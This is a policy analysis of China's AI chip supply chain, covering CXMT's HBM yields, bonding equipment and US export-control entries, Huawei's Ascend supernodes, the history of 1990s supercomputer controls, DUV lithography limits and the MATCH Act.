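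CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the country's best hope for HBM. It is the world's fourth-largest DRAM supplier, with about a tenth of global revenue. On 20 September it said that its fifth-generation process had entered mass production and that it prints features 11.95 nanometres apart by quadruple patterning, which repeats several manufacturing steps to make finer patterns. The Business Times' *China’s CXMT says new memory chip platform enters mass production* (2026) reports that CXMT developed critical steps jointly with Chinese equipment makers. A CXMT executive said the process matches the most advanced in mass production anywhere. TechInsights, which measured a spacing of 14.8 nanometres on the previous generation, has not yet analysed the new one.

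CXMT's HBM is less advanced. The company has supplied Huawei with samples of HBM3, and in September Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described an early run of HBM3E, the next version. Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs* names Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, and T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, as companies testing it. CXMT expected to start limited production by the end of the year and expand it in 2027.

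The Standard reports that people familiar with the plans told Reuters in October that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. A stack works only if every layer works, so if each layer succeeds with probability y, a stack of n layers has a yield of yⁿ. For eight layers, a stack yield of 70% means that about 96% of layers succeed, and a yield of 25% means that about 84% do. A modest improvement per layer would therefore raise CXMT's output a lot. At the reported yields, CXMT needs nearly three times as many dies as SK Hynix for each working stack.

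In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. For Chinese chips on the scale of the H200, however, the memory's generation matters less than the number of working stacks. Eight stacks as fast as those on the H100 would deliver 5.4 terabytes a second, more than the H200 gets from six stacks but far less than Rubin gets from eight.

CXMT is building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM for at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion), and aims to finish it this year. Tom's Hardware reports a capacity of about 30,000 units a month but doesn't define a unit. If a unit is one stack, the plant could supply only enough HBM for 45,000 chips a year with eight stacks each. If a unit is a DRAM wafer, with about 500 dies of HBM size, the plant could make almost half a million working stacks a month even at a 25% yield. Those 30,000 wafers would be a tenth of the roughly 300,000 that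 CXMT's three factories can process each month.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to hold back on HBM. In the first half of 2026 it earned a gross margin of nearly 85% on its main business, ordinary DRAM, and it gives up that margin on every wafer it uses for low-yield HBM. Its stock market prospectus lists no HBM project. Neil Shah of Counterpoint called its HBM capability "unproven at scale", and people familiar with CXMT put it three to five years behind the leaders.

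Huawei designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it. In March it launched the Atlas 350, an accelerator card with an Ascend 950PR chip and 112 gigabytes of this memory. The bandwidth Huawei announced for the 950PR is only half that of the 910C, so the chip is better suited to processing prompts than to generating answers. Other potential Chinese HBM makers look weak. XMC, a foundry in Wuhan, has been building a line for 3,000 wafers a month since 2024, but nobody has confirmed production there. SwaySure, a Shenzhen company with reported backing from Huawei, is still building a 28 nm DRAM factory, and the analyst Jim Handy doubts it could make HBM.

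Stockpiles have covered much of the shortfall. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained about 13 million HBM stacks before the ban, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs with eight stacks each. Huawei has been using up the stock since that estimate. In October, sources said that Chinese chipmakers were buying HBM through unofficial channels at several times the normal price and still could not get enough to raise output. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller rivals had increased their chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

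These reports are the best evidence that the HBM control limits Chinese production. The control does not affect memory inside chips that Washington has approved. The 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong contain about 3.6 million HBM3E stacks. Some Chinese designers avoid HBM. Axera's AX8860P, a chip for running models, uses the LPDDR5X memory found in phones, and other companies are trying to bond ordinary DRAM directly onto the processor. This bonding requires the same kind of machine as LogicFolding.

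### Machines for stacking and bonding

Two types of bonder matter for these products. Thermocompression bonders join dies with solder bumps, which work at spacings of tens of micrometres. At much finer spacings, molten solder from one bump can touch the next and cause a short circuit. Hybrid bonders use no solder and can work at spacings down to about a micrometre.

Some hybrid bonders work wafer-to-wafer, the method Huawei uses for the Kirin 9050 Pro, and others work die-to-wafer. Die-to-wafer machines are slower, but they let the manufacturer test the dies first and use only good ones.

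| Headquarters | Main suppliers | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Besi | die-to-wafer hybrid bonders |
| Austria | EV Group | wafer-to-wafer bonders |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Shibaura, Toray Engineering | wafer-to-wafer bonders (Tokyo Electron), die bonders (the others) |
| Korea | Hanmi, Semes, Hanwha Semitech | mainly thermocompression bonders for HBM |
| Singapore | ASMPT, Kulicke & Soffa | thermocompression bonders, some hybrid |
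| China | Naura, Piotech | hybrid bonders |

Hsiao (2026) reports in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* that ASML is also pursuing the hybrid bonding market. China's largest toolmakers are entering it partly by buying their way in.

The other machines in the process matter as much as the bonder. Polishing has to leave the copper pads slightly recessed. A trapped particle one micrometre across can hold two wafers apart over an area thousands of times wider than the particle, so manufacturers clean and inspect the surfaces just before bonding. HBM also requires etchers to make and expose the TSVs and grinders to thin the wafers.

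### Which machines need a licence

The December 2024 rule covers the etchers but barely touches the bonders. The table shows how the rule text treats each step.

| Step | Entry and limit | Licence for all of China |
|---|---|---|
| Etching TSV holes | 3B001.c.4: holes at least ten times as deep as wide, etch rate above 7 micrometres a minute, depth variation of 2% or less | yes |
| Exposing the TSVs | 3B001.c.3: machines that correct for uneven grinding and detect when the copper appears | yes |
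| Thinning wafers | 3B991.b.1.k: wafers under 100 micrometres thick | no |
| Polishing | excluded by a note to 3B991 if the machine polishes one side | no |
| Bonding dies | 3B991.b.3: placement finer than 10 micrometres, among other features | no |
| Inspecting patterned wafers | 3B993.q.1: defects of 21 nanometres or smaller | only for some buyers and uses |

BIS set the TSV limits to cover advanced packaging but not older uses. The rule also covers foreign-made TSV etchers shipped to China, unless they come from an exempt country, such as Japan, or from one with equivalent controls.

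Bonders fall under 3B991, an entry that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, which on its own requires no licence for China. The entry lists die bonders for "hybrid integrated circuits", an old term for circuits that combine separate components on one base, which is unrelated to hybrid bonding. No item names wafer-to-wafer bonders. The closest is equipment "for producing multiple bonds in a single operation", such as tape bonders, and it is unclear whether BIS would apply this to a machine that makes 50 million connections at once.

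Stricter rules apply to certain Chinese chip factories on the Entity List, which BIS marks with "Footnote 5". For these buyers US law can reach machines made abroad, including those in 3B991. BIS presumes that any machine containing a chip meets the test for US jurisdiction, because almost every chip factory uses American tools. Whether a supplier then needs a licence depends on where it ships from and where it has its headquarters:

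- Besi, EV Group and Tokyo Electron need none for a bonder shipped from home, because the Netherlands, Austria and Japan are exempt. Besi needs none from Malaysia either, since there the rule holds companies from exempt countries only to the narrower 3B993 list.
- Hanmi needs none from Korea. Korea is not exempt, but for shipments from there the rule again covers only 3B993.
- ASMPT needs one from Singapore or Malaysia if its bonder fits the 3B991 description.
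- On a literal reading, Naura needs one to sell such a bonder to a Footnote 5 factory in China, which BIS has little means of enforcing.

CXMT was not among the Footnote 5 companies when BIS introduced the category. The rule on advanced-node factories can still apply to a bonder made in the United States, or otherwise subject to US law, if the seller knows the machine will go to a factory making advanced DRAM.

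Parts for bonders face tighter limits than the bonders themselves. Sellers need a licence to send any item on the control list to China for developing or producing chipmaking equipment, including 3B991 machines. An American supplier may therefore need a licence to sell Naura a component for a bonder, while a European company can sell the finished machine to a Chinese packaging plant without a US licence.

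Allied governments do not appear to have filled the gap. Japan's 2023 list covers cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection machines but has no category for bonders, and the Dutch rules of that year covered lithography and some deposition machines.

### Bonding machines as a control point

One argument for controlling bonders is that every HBM stack and every folded chip needs one. Analysts cited by Hsiao describe denser stacking and connecting as one of the few ways left for Chinese companies to narrow the performance gap. Another argument is that the best machines come from a few companies in countries that already coordinate chip controls with Washington. China's HBM yields are also low, so better bonders and the engineers who maintain them would help CXMT now.

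Wafer-to-wafer bonding is the hardest to restrict because Chinese companies already use it on a large scale. Huawei says it reached its 1.5-micrometre pitch with 40 nm-generation tools, so limits on fine lithography do not prevent this kind of bonding. YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, can process about 200,000 wafers a month and bonds its memory cells to their control circuits using a method called Xtacking. Samsung licensed YMTC's bonding patents in February 2025. New controls would not remove the machines already in Chinese factories, but withholding spare parts and service would make them harder to run.

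Thermocompression bonders are harder to control than hybrid bonders. CXMT needs them for its current HBM, but makers in Korea, Japan and Singapore compete to sell them, and solder joints tens of micrometres apart need less precision than hybrid bonding. CXMT's Shanghai plant is due to open within weeks, so the company has probably bought much of its first set of machines. A ban could still slow the expansion planned for 2027 if Korea joined it.

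Die-to-wafer hybrid bonders are the better target because AI chips need them more than phone chips do. In the simple yield model, with one defect per ten square centimetres, about 89% of Kirin-sized dies (121 square millimetres) would work. Bonding untested wafers would then give 79% working pairs, a loss Huawei can accept. At 665 square millimetres, the estimated size of the dies in the Ascend 910C, only 51% of dies and 26% of pairs would work. A die-to-wafer machine would let the manufacturer test dies first and pair only good ones, producing nearly twice as many working stacks from the same wafers. Spare circuits raise all these yields, but testing first still gives more working stacks.

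Chinese suppliers are trying to close this gap too. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a report in the Korean newspaper *ETNews*, says that Naura is developing hybrid bonding tools, while AMEC is working on plasma machines for cutting wafers and HuaHai Qingke on polishing equipment. These companies can reuse what they know from making etching, deposition and polishing machines for chip factories. Much of the new equipment is still in early validation, so it is too soon to say whether it can match Besi's in accuracy and speed.

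Opponents of controls argue that a ban would give Chinese toolmakers their first large customers. Chinese factories can now choose between a proven foreign machine and an untested domestic one, and a ban would leave them only the domestic one. Besi and EV Group would lose revenue that pays for their next generation of machines. Hybrid bonders also make camera sensors and flash memory, so a broad rule would affect many products that have nothing to do with AI.

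Supporters can answer that Beijing is already pushing its factories towards domestic tools, so foreign suppliers will lose much of this market anyway. The ban on HBM sales is a partial test of the two views. It encouraged CXMT to develop its own HBM, as opponents would predict, but two years later Chinese AI chipmakers still cannot get enough of it. The same may not happen with bonders, because Chinese companies have more experience with bonding than they had with HBM.

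BIS could avoid some of the objections by controlling only die-to-wafer bonders that place dies to within a fraction of a micrometre, leaving thermocompression bonders and most older equipment uncontrolled. The rule would work only if the Netherlands adopted it too, since Besi can ship from there or Malaysia without a US licence, and if Singapore and Japan did not become alternative sources. The benefit would shrink once Naura's machines qualify for volume production. Huawei does not plan to fold its AI chips until about 2030, which gives Chinese toolmakers several years to reach that point.

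## Linking many chips into one system

A company that cannot get the fastest chips can use a larger number of slower ones, but how much speed this adds depends on the links between them. In the keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Eric Xu (2025), then Huawei's rotating chairman, said that the company began researching its own link technology in 2019. Because it had no access to advanced manufacturing processes, it chose to concentrate on combining chips.

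### How chips share a model

Engineers can split a model's work in several ways. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains on different text, and the groups average their corrections to the weights after every step. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next chip. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the traffic from both methods as modest.

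Two other methods need far more communication. Tensor parallelism divides each matrix multiplication among several chips, which have to combine their partial results in every layer. Expert parallelism suits models such as DeepSeek-R1, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. It places the experts on different chips, so the data for each token has to travel to the right chips and back in each layer that has experts.

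If chips stop computing while they exchange data, the time for one step is

step time = F ÷ (n × s) + D ÷ b

where F is the number of operations in the step, n the number of chips, s the speed each chip reaches, D the data each chip has to exchange and b the bandwidth of its links.

Suppose 64 chips share a step of 3,200 trillion operations and each does 500 trillion a second, so computing takes 0.1 seconds. If each chip must also exchange 20 gigabytes over an ordinary 400-gigabit network connection, which carries 50 gigabytes a second, communication takes 0.4 seconds and the chips are idle 80% of the time. At 800 gigabytes a second, about the rated link speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C, communication takes 0.025 seconds and the chips are idle 20% of the time.

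Slow links also reduce the benefit of adding chips. Doubling the number of chips to 128 cuts computing time to 0.05 seconds. If each chip still exchanges 20 gigabytes, the step time on the slow network falls from 0.5 to 0.45 seconds, an 11% gain in speed. On the fast links it falls from 0.125 to 0.075 seconds, a 67% gain. Programmers can avoid some of the waiting by letting chips compute on one batch while they exchange data for another, so the formula gives the worst case.

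Most AI clusters have fast links only within each eight-chip server and use a slower network between servers. Many operators therefore keep tensor and expert parallelism within one server, according to Zuo and colleagues. A supernode, which Huawei calls a SuperPoD, extends the fast links to dozens, hundreds or thousands of chips. Engineers call this scaling up, as opposed to scaling out, which joins separate machines over an ordinary network.

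### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei launched its first large supernode in March 2025. It connects 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 general-purpose processors, and Huawei's cloud division rents it out as CloudMatrix 384. All the chips communicate through Unified Bus, Huawei's own link protocol, which lets any chip read another chip's memory directly. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, describe the speed and delay of these links as uniform across the system.

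The system fills 16 racks, 12 for the chips and four for the switches that connect them. Copper cables can link two racks at most, according to Xu, so Huawei had to use optical fibre. A transceiver at each end of a fibre converts electrical signals to light and back. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report from April 2025, counts 6,912 transceivers, or 18 per chip. Nvidia's rival, the GB200 NVL72, puts 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack, close enough together to connect with copper.

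In 2022 Nvidia announced a system of 256 H100s with a similar optical design. Patel and colleagues say the company never put it into production because the transceivers and the two layers of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's 910C chip had about a third of the speed of Nvidia's Blackwell, but that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system more than made up for this by using five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack. CloudMatrix reached 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, against 180 quadrillion for the rack, and had 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. They judged Huawei to be a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in linking them.

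### The Ascend 950 SuperPoD

Xu announced the successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, in September 2025. It was to link up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, with 1,152 terabytes of memory. The system Huawei exhibited in Shanghai in July 2026 was much smaller. Zhou and She saw a row of 20 cabinets with 1,024 chips (*From chips to systems*, 2026).

Huawei's product page also lists a maximum of 1,024 chips. It lists 96 gigabytes of memory and 1.68 terabytes a second of link bandwidth for each chip, compared with the 144 gigabytes and 2 terabytes a second Xu had announced. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* notes that Huawei still describes the design as scaling to 8,192 chips. Huawei says these supernodes are in large-scale commercial use but has not said how big the installed ones are.

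The table compares each Huawei system with the Nvidia rack from about the same date. All figures are theoretical peaks, with speeds in quadrillions of operations a second. The 8-bit speed of CloudMatrix 384 is calculated from efficiency figures in Zuo and colleagues. It applies only to whole-number arithmetic, which suits running models better than training them.

| | CloudMatrix 384 (2025) | GB200 NVL72 (2025) | Atlas 950 (2026) | Rubin rack (2026) |
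|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 1,024 | 72 |
| 16-bit speed | 300 | 180 | 498 | 288 |
| 8-bit speed | about 580 | 360 | 941 | 1,260 |
| 4-bit speed | none | 720 | 1,826 | 2,520 |
| Memory (TB) | 49 | 14 | 98 | 21 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,230 | 580 | 4,100 | 1,380 |

In 2025 Huawei's system was ahead on every measure except 4-bit speed. The Atlas 950 has 14 times as many chips as the Rubin rack but only three-quarters of its 8-bit speed. It still has almost five times the memory capacity and three times the memory bandwidth, so it should do relatively well at generating text.

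The estimate that an Ascend has a third of a Blackwell's speed described the 910C and is now out of date, although *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026) still repeated it in July. At 16 bits, the newer 950DT does about 0.49 quadrillion operations a second, a fifth of the B200's speed and an eighth of Rubin's. Its TPP is about 7,800, well below the 910C's 12,800. Huawei instead improved the links between chips, the memory bandwidth and the choice of number formats.

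Xu's own comparison was more favorable to Huawei. He claimed that the planned 8,192-chip system would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's Rubin rack, then called NVL144, and 6.7 times the computing power. The 144 in Nvidia's name counted dies, two in each of 72 packages. Huawei counts its own two-die 910C as one chip, and by that method its system would have had 114 times as many processors as Nvidia's. In *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super*, Peddie compared floor space. Huawei needed 160 cabinets for 16 quintillion 4-bit operations a second, while Nvidia reached 18 quintillion with five racks.

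### Results on real models

Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix 384 and reported that each chip processed 6,688 tokens a second in prefill. In decoding, each chip generated 1,943 tokens a second with a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, and 538 with a limit of 15 milliseconds. A tighter limit means smaller batches, so each pass through the weights serves fewer users.

The decoding setup spread the model's experts over 320 processor dies, or 160 chips, with at most one expert per die. Eight-chip servers on an ordinary network would struggle to do this because every token would have to cross the slow links between servers in almost every layer. The result is good evidence that Unified Bus works at this scale.

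The paper by Zuo and colleagues is weaker evidence that Huawei has caught up with Nvidia. They say their system beat published results for the H100 and H800 in tokens per unit of peak computing power. That measure corrects for the Ascend's lower peak, so a chip can score higher on it and still produce fewer tokens. The Nvidia figures came from other teams using different software, and the comparison leaves out the GB200 NVL72, the Nvidia system on sale at the time.

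There is less public evidence on training. Zhou and She report that Feixing No. 1, a computing platform that Huawei and the Chinese AI company iFlytek launched in October 2023, at first trained models with about 30% of the efficiency of an Nvidia cluster of similar size. Better software and a better division of the work later raised this to between 84% and 93%. They do not say which Nvidia chips the cluster used or who measured the efficiency. Still, the improvement shows that a badly tuned cluster can lose much of its performance.

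Xu gave only projections for the Atlas 950. He expected the 8,192-chip version to train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system, although it would have 21 times as many chips. Huawei's estimate implies that each chip would contribute about a fifth less, and real losses may be larger. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei called its tests of the 950DT good and expects many Chinese developers to start training on it next year. Outsiders may be able to test it sooner, since TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gave 30 September as the service's opening date in China and 30 November for other markets.

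Many customers do not need systems this large. Most supernodes in China had fewer than 100 chips in July, according to Zhou and She. Peng Li, co-founder of the Chinese chip designer MetaX, told them that 64 were enough for many current models and that larger systems could add needless cost. She had an interest in saying so because MetaX sells a 64-chip cabinet, but Nvidia also stopped at 72 chips.

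### Trading quality for quantity

Matching the peak 16-bit performance of one GB200 rack would take about 230 Ascend 910Cs. Together they would use more electricity and silicon than the rack and break down more often.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kilowatts and the Nvidia rack 145. Huawei's system uses 2.3 times as much power for the same 16-bit speed, or 2.5 times according to Patel and colleagues. It uses 1.8 times as much for the same memory bandwidth and only 1.1 times as much for the same memory capacity.

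The gap seems to have widened since. Huawei lists a power draw of about 100 kilowatts for an Atlas 950 cabinet of 64 chips, which comes to roughly 1.6 megawatts for 1,024 chips, not counting the switch cabinets. If a cabinet draws that much, it uses about four times as much energy per 8-bit operation as Nvidia's 2025 rack.

Chinese operators can afford the extra electricity. Tom's Hardware reports that electricity in some Chinese regions averaged $56 a megawatt-hour in 2025, while the national average in 2022 was about $91. At $56, running CloudMatrix 384 for a year costs about $274,000, while running enough Nvidia racks to match its 16-bit speed would cost about $119,000. Excluding the cost of cooling the building, the difference is roughly $400 a year for each Ascend chip, which is small next to the price of an AI chip. China also has enough electricity. Patel and colleagues write that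 since 2011 it has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid.

Systems with more parts break down more often. If each chip and its links fail independently once in m hours on average, a system of n chips has a failure every m ÷ n hours. If m is 50,000 hours, a round figure for illustration, a 72-chip rack would have a failure about once a month, CloudMatrix 384 every five days, a 1,024-chip system every two days and an 8,192-chip system every six hours. A training run usually stops when one chip fails and restarts from its last saved state. If each failure wastes half an hour, the 8,192-chip system loses 8% of its time and the 1,024-chip system 1%.

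Huawei has put much of its effort into this problem. Xu said the new links detect a fault on an optical path within about 100 nanoseconds and switch to a spare one without affecting the software. He also claimed a hundredfold gain in the reliability of optical links. To reduce the number of parts, Huawei's next supernode, with 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, will mount optical units beside the processors. According to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), 5,500 of these units replace 40,000 plug-in transceivers and save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. Huawei promises 99.8% availability, which would mean about 18 hours of downtime a year. No customer has yet tested that claim, since the first Ascend 960 chips are due in early 2027.

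Silicon is the hardest part of these systems for China to supply. CloudMatrix 384 contains 768 processor dies, compared with 144 in Nvidia's rack. Patel and colleagues concluded that China's AI industry faces a shortage of silicon, not power. Faster links reduce the computing performance wasted when many chips work together, but they do not raise the combined peak performance of the chips Huawei can obtain.

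### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to limit computing power by rating machines one at a time. In the 1990s sellers needed a licence to export a computer to China if its speed exceeded a limit in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From January 1996 the limit was 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The government kept raising the limits as ordinary computers got faster, and in August 2000 it set a single limit of 28,000.

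By then researchers were linking ordinary computers into clusters that far exceeded it. In its December 2000 report *Export Controls*, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, said people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The fastest mass-market processors that August ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so about 20 of them would have been enough. GAO called the controls ineffective because they could not stop a country from linking many uncontrolled machines. The report included a photograph of one such cluster at a research centre in India, which was in the same licensing tier as China.

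Seymour Goodman of Stanford University and two colleagues had examined the limits of these controls five years earlier in *Building on the Basics* (1995), which concluded that the government could not effectively control exports of certain computers. The study became much of the basis for the looser rules that President Clinton announced that October. In *Export Controls* (1998), GAO objected that the study lacked evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern might use them. The clusters that GAO described two years later provided some of the missing evidence.

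Today's chip thresholds have some of the same weaknesses. GAO found that MTOPS depended mostly on a processor's clock speed and ignored its memory and connections, so machines with equal ratings could differ twofold in delivered performance. TPP also leaves out memory and connections, and BIS dropped its separate limit on connection speed in 2023. About 1,200 H20s would match the peak 16-bit performance of a GB200 rack, and a Chinese company could buy them without a licence until April 2025.

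Anyone could buy the processors used in a cluster in 2000, and makers expected to produce tens of thousands a month of each type. An AI supernode, by contrast, needs chips that few foundries can make and memory that is scarce in China. BIS also learned to guard against small building blocks, through its performance density limit. Two of its newer rules apply to totals. The January 2026 policy caps the combined TPP of a chip's exports, and the November rule covers data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

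The controls of the 1990s also had a different aim, which was to keep particular military calculations out of reach. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, the 1998 study by Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Patrick Homer, listed 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Once a country could build a cluster fast enough for one of these calculations, the limit no longer kept that calculation out of reach. AI developers can nearly always use more computing power, so a control that makes it scarcer or more expensive still slows them down, even if it cannot stop them from building a large system.

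The skill needed to run a cluster is a weaker barrier than it may seem. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to run, because operators without a vendor's software had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. But Huawei sells its supernodes with software for these tasks, and Feixing No. 1 became about three times as efficient within a few years.

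Officials have also overestimated how soon powerful computers would become widely available. After the 2000 report, the government raised the limit again because it expected computers with 32 Itanium processors to be widely available. GAO found that this had not happened and called the decision "analytically weak", according to IT World Canada. A forecast that China will soon have as many chips as it wants could be wrong in the same way. In September Huawei reported more than 1,000 supernodes of the 910C generation in use, up from 300 a year earlier, but admitted that it still could not make enough chips to meet demand in China.

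## Lithography limits and the number of chips China can make

Huawei's supernodes use far more silicon than Nvidia's racks, and Chinese foundries have to print it without EUV machines. Printing without EUV makes each wafer more expensive and leaves fewer working dies on it. The number of AI chips China can make depends on which lithography machines its foundries own, how well engineers maintain them, and whether the foundries can buy more.

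### What one EUV exposure replaces

The finest lines a lithography machine can print depend on its light and its lens. The smallest pitch, the distance at which lines can repeat, is

smallest pitch = λ ÷ (2 × NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, grows with the width of the cone of light that the lens focuses. The best DUV machines keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With 193-nanometre light, these immersion machines cannot print a pitch below 71 nanometres in one exposure. A standard EUV machine has an NA of 0.33 and a limit of about 20 nanometres.

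*Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports that the wires in SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, repeat every 32.5 nanometres. Doubling the number of lines from one DUV exposure gets SMIC only to 36 nanometres, so it has to quadruple them. In the method Notebookcheck describes, one machine prints coarse lines and another coats them with a thin film. Etchers remove the film everywhere except on the sides of the lines, then remove the lines, which leaves two thin walls in place of each line. Repeating the process on those walls doubles the number again, and further exposures cut the resulting lines into separate wires.

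KOCPC notes that an EUV machine can print such a pattern in one exposure, while each extra DUV step adds a mask layer and another chance of misalignment. Alignment is harder for Chinese foundries because they cannot buy ASML's most precise DUV machines. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, the newest model aligns layers to within less than a nanometre, while a model approved for China aligns them to within 1.6 nanometres, about a tenth of the width of an N+3 wire.

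*SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026) compares SMIC's N+3 process with TSMC's older N6, which uses EUV for some layers. N+3 has slightly higher transistor density, but SemiAnalysis found that SMIC needed far more aggressive multi-patterning to achieve it and that its process is less mature and more expensive.

### Machines, parts and servicing

Chinese foundries still had a wide choice of tools after the Dutch government banned EUV sales and required licences for the best DUV machines. In September 2024 the Dutch government also took over licensing of two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from Washington, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X against further controls.

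Chinese companies spent more than $13 billion on DUV tools between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, and has since fallen to around 20%. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng* counts 343 ASML DUV machines in China at the start of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives a similar estimate, more than double the number at the end of 2023.

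These machines need regular maintenance, parts and software updates. A foundry that relies on multiple exposures depends more on servicing than one with EUV, because the extra exposures make the machines work harder and small errors build up from one exposure to the next. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) describes servicing as a stronger lever than new sales and reports that yields would start to degrade within 12 to 18 months without it. ASML still does limited servicing in China.

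The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act), a bill that Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced in April 2026, would restrict both sales and servicing. His first version covered every immersion DUV machine. The House Foreign Affairs Committee narrowed it three weeks later after industry objections and approved it by 36 votes to 8. The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China* explains that the committee's text tells US agencies to identify "key chokepoint" equipment, such as the light sources for DUV machines, and to press allies for controls as strict as America's. The Senate's version again covered all immersion machines. It gave Washington 150 days to act, with one possible delay of up to 90 days, while the House text gave it 240 days.

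On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, Eastland reported the next day in Bloomberg's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one, and its leaders had not published the final text. The proposal would have American officials first negotiate with allies and then apply US controls to foreign companies directly. Negotiators had softened the servicing provision, so ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright.

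The Dutch government and the European Commission oppose the bill. Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, plans to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

### SMIC's position and China's own machines

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology. Further shrinking will be difficult. David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein says that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

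Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences have made a newer type of transistor with DUV machines and suggested a route to 3 nm performance. An analyst cited in TecnoAndroid's *Transistor GAA cinesi* is less optimistic, because he thinks the contacts and lowest wires will limit SMIC whichever transistor it uses. He expects about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, a fifth more than N+3 and roughly the level of TSMC's 5 nm process, which entered mass production in 2020.

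Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes an SMIC plan to raise 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and then to half a million by 2030. The fivefold increase implies a starting point of about 20,000. Tao puts SMIC's total capacity in September at 1.12 million wafers a month of the older 200-millimetre size, equivalent to about 500,000 of today's 300-millimetre wafers. The advanced lines therefore make up roughly 4% of the total.

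China's own lithography machines cannot yet support such an expansion. VietTimes puts domestic DUV output at about five machines a year, and at that rate it would take almost 70 years to replace the ASML machines already in China. In November, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment exhibited a model of a new "dry" machine, which has no water film. The company told Global Times (*SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*) that units on production lines had processed more than 10 million wafers. Air limits NA to less than 1, so a dry machine cannot print a pitch below about 97 nanometres in one exposure. Dry machines can free immersion machines for the finest layers, but cannot replace them on those layers. The Information reported in July that an unnamed Chinese company had begun making immersion machines, but analysts doubt that it can increase production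 quickly.

China is also trying to build an EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and that the government wanted working chips by 2028. Nearly a year later, the Chinese telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang still named the most advanced lithography machines as a bottleneck.

### From wafers to computing power

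A country's yearly output of AI computing power is

output = W × N × Y × s

where W is the number of wafers it gives to AI chips, N the number of dies that fit on each wafer, Y the share that work and s the speed of one die, here in TPP. For a 300-millimetre wafer and dies of A square millimetres, a common approximation is

N = π × 150² ÷ A − π × 300 ÷ √(2A)

in which the second term removes the incomplete dies at the edge.

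The table applies this to one wafer of each chip. It uses the estimated die areas of 665 square millimetres for the Ascend 910C and 814 for each of the two Nvidia chips. The yields of 40% for multi-patterned advanced chips and 80% for normal production are rough figures from industry insiders, according to Hindustan Times.

| | Ascend 910C | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies that fit on a wafer | 80 | 63 | 63 |
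| Yield | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Working dies | 32 | 50 | 50 |
| TPP per die | 6,400 | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| TPP per wafer | 205,000 | 1.0 million | 3.5 million |

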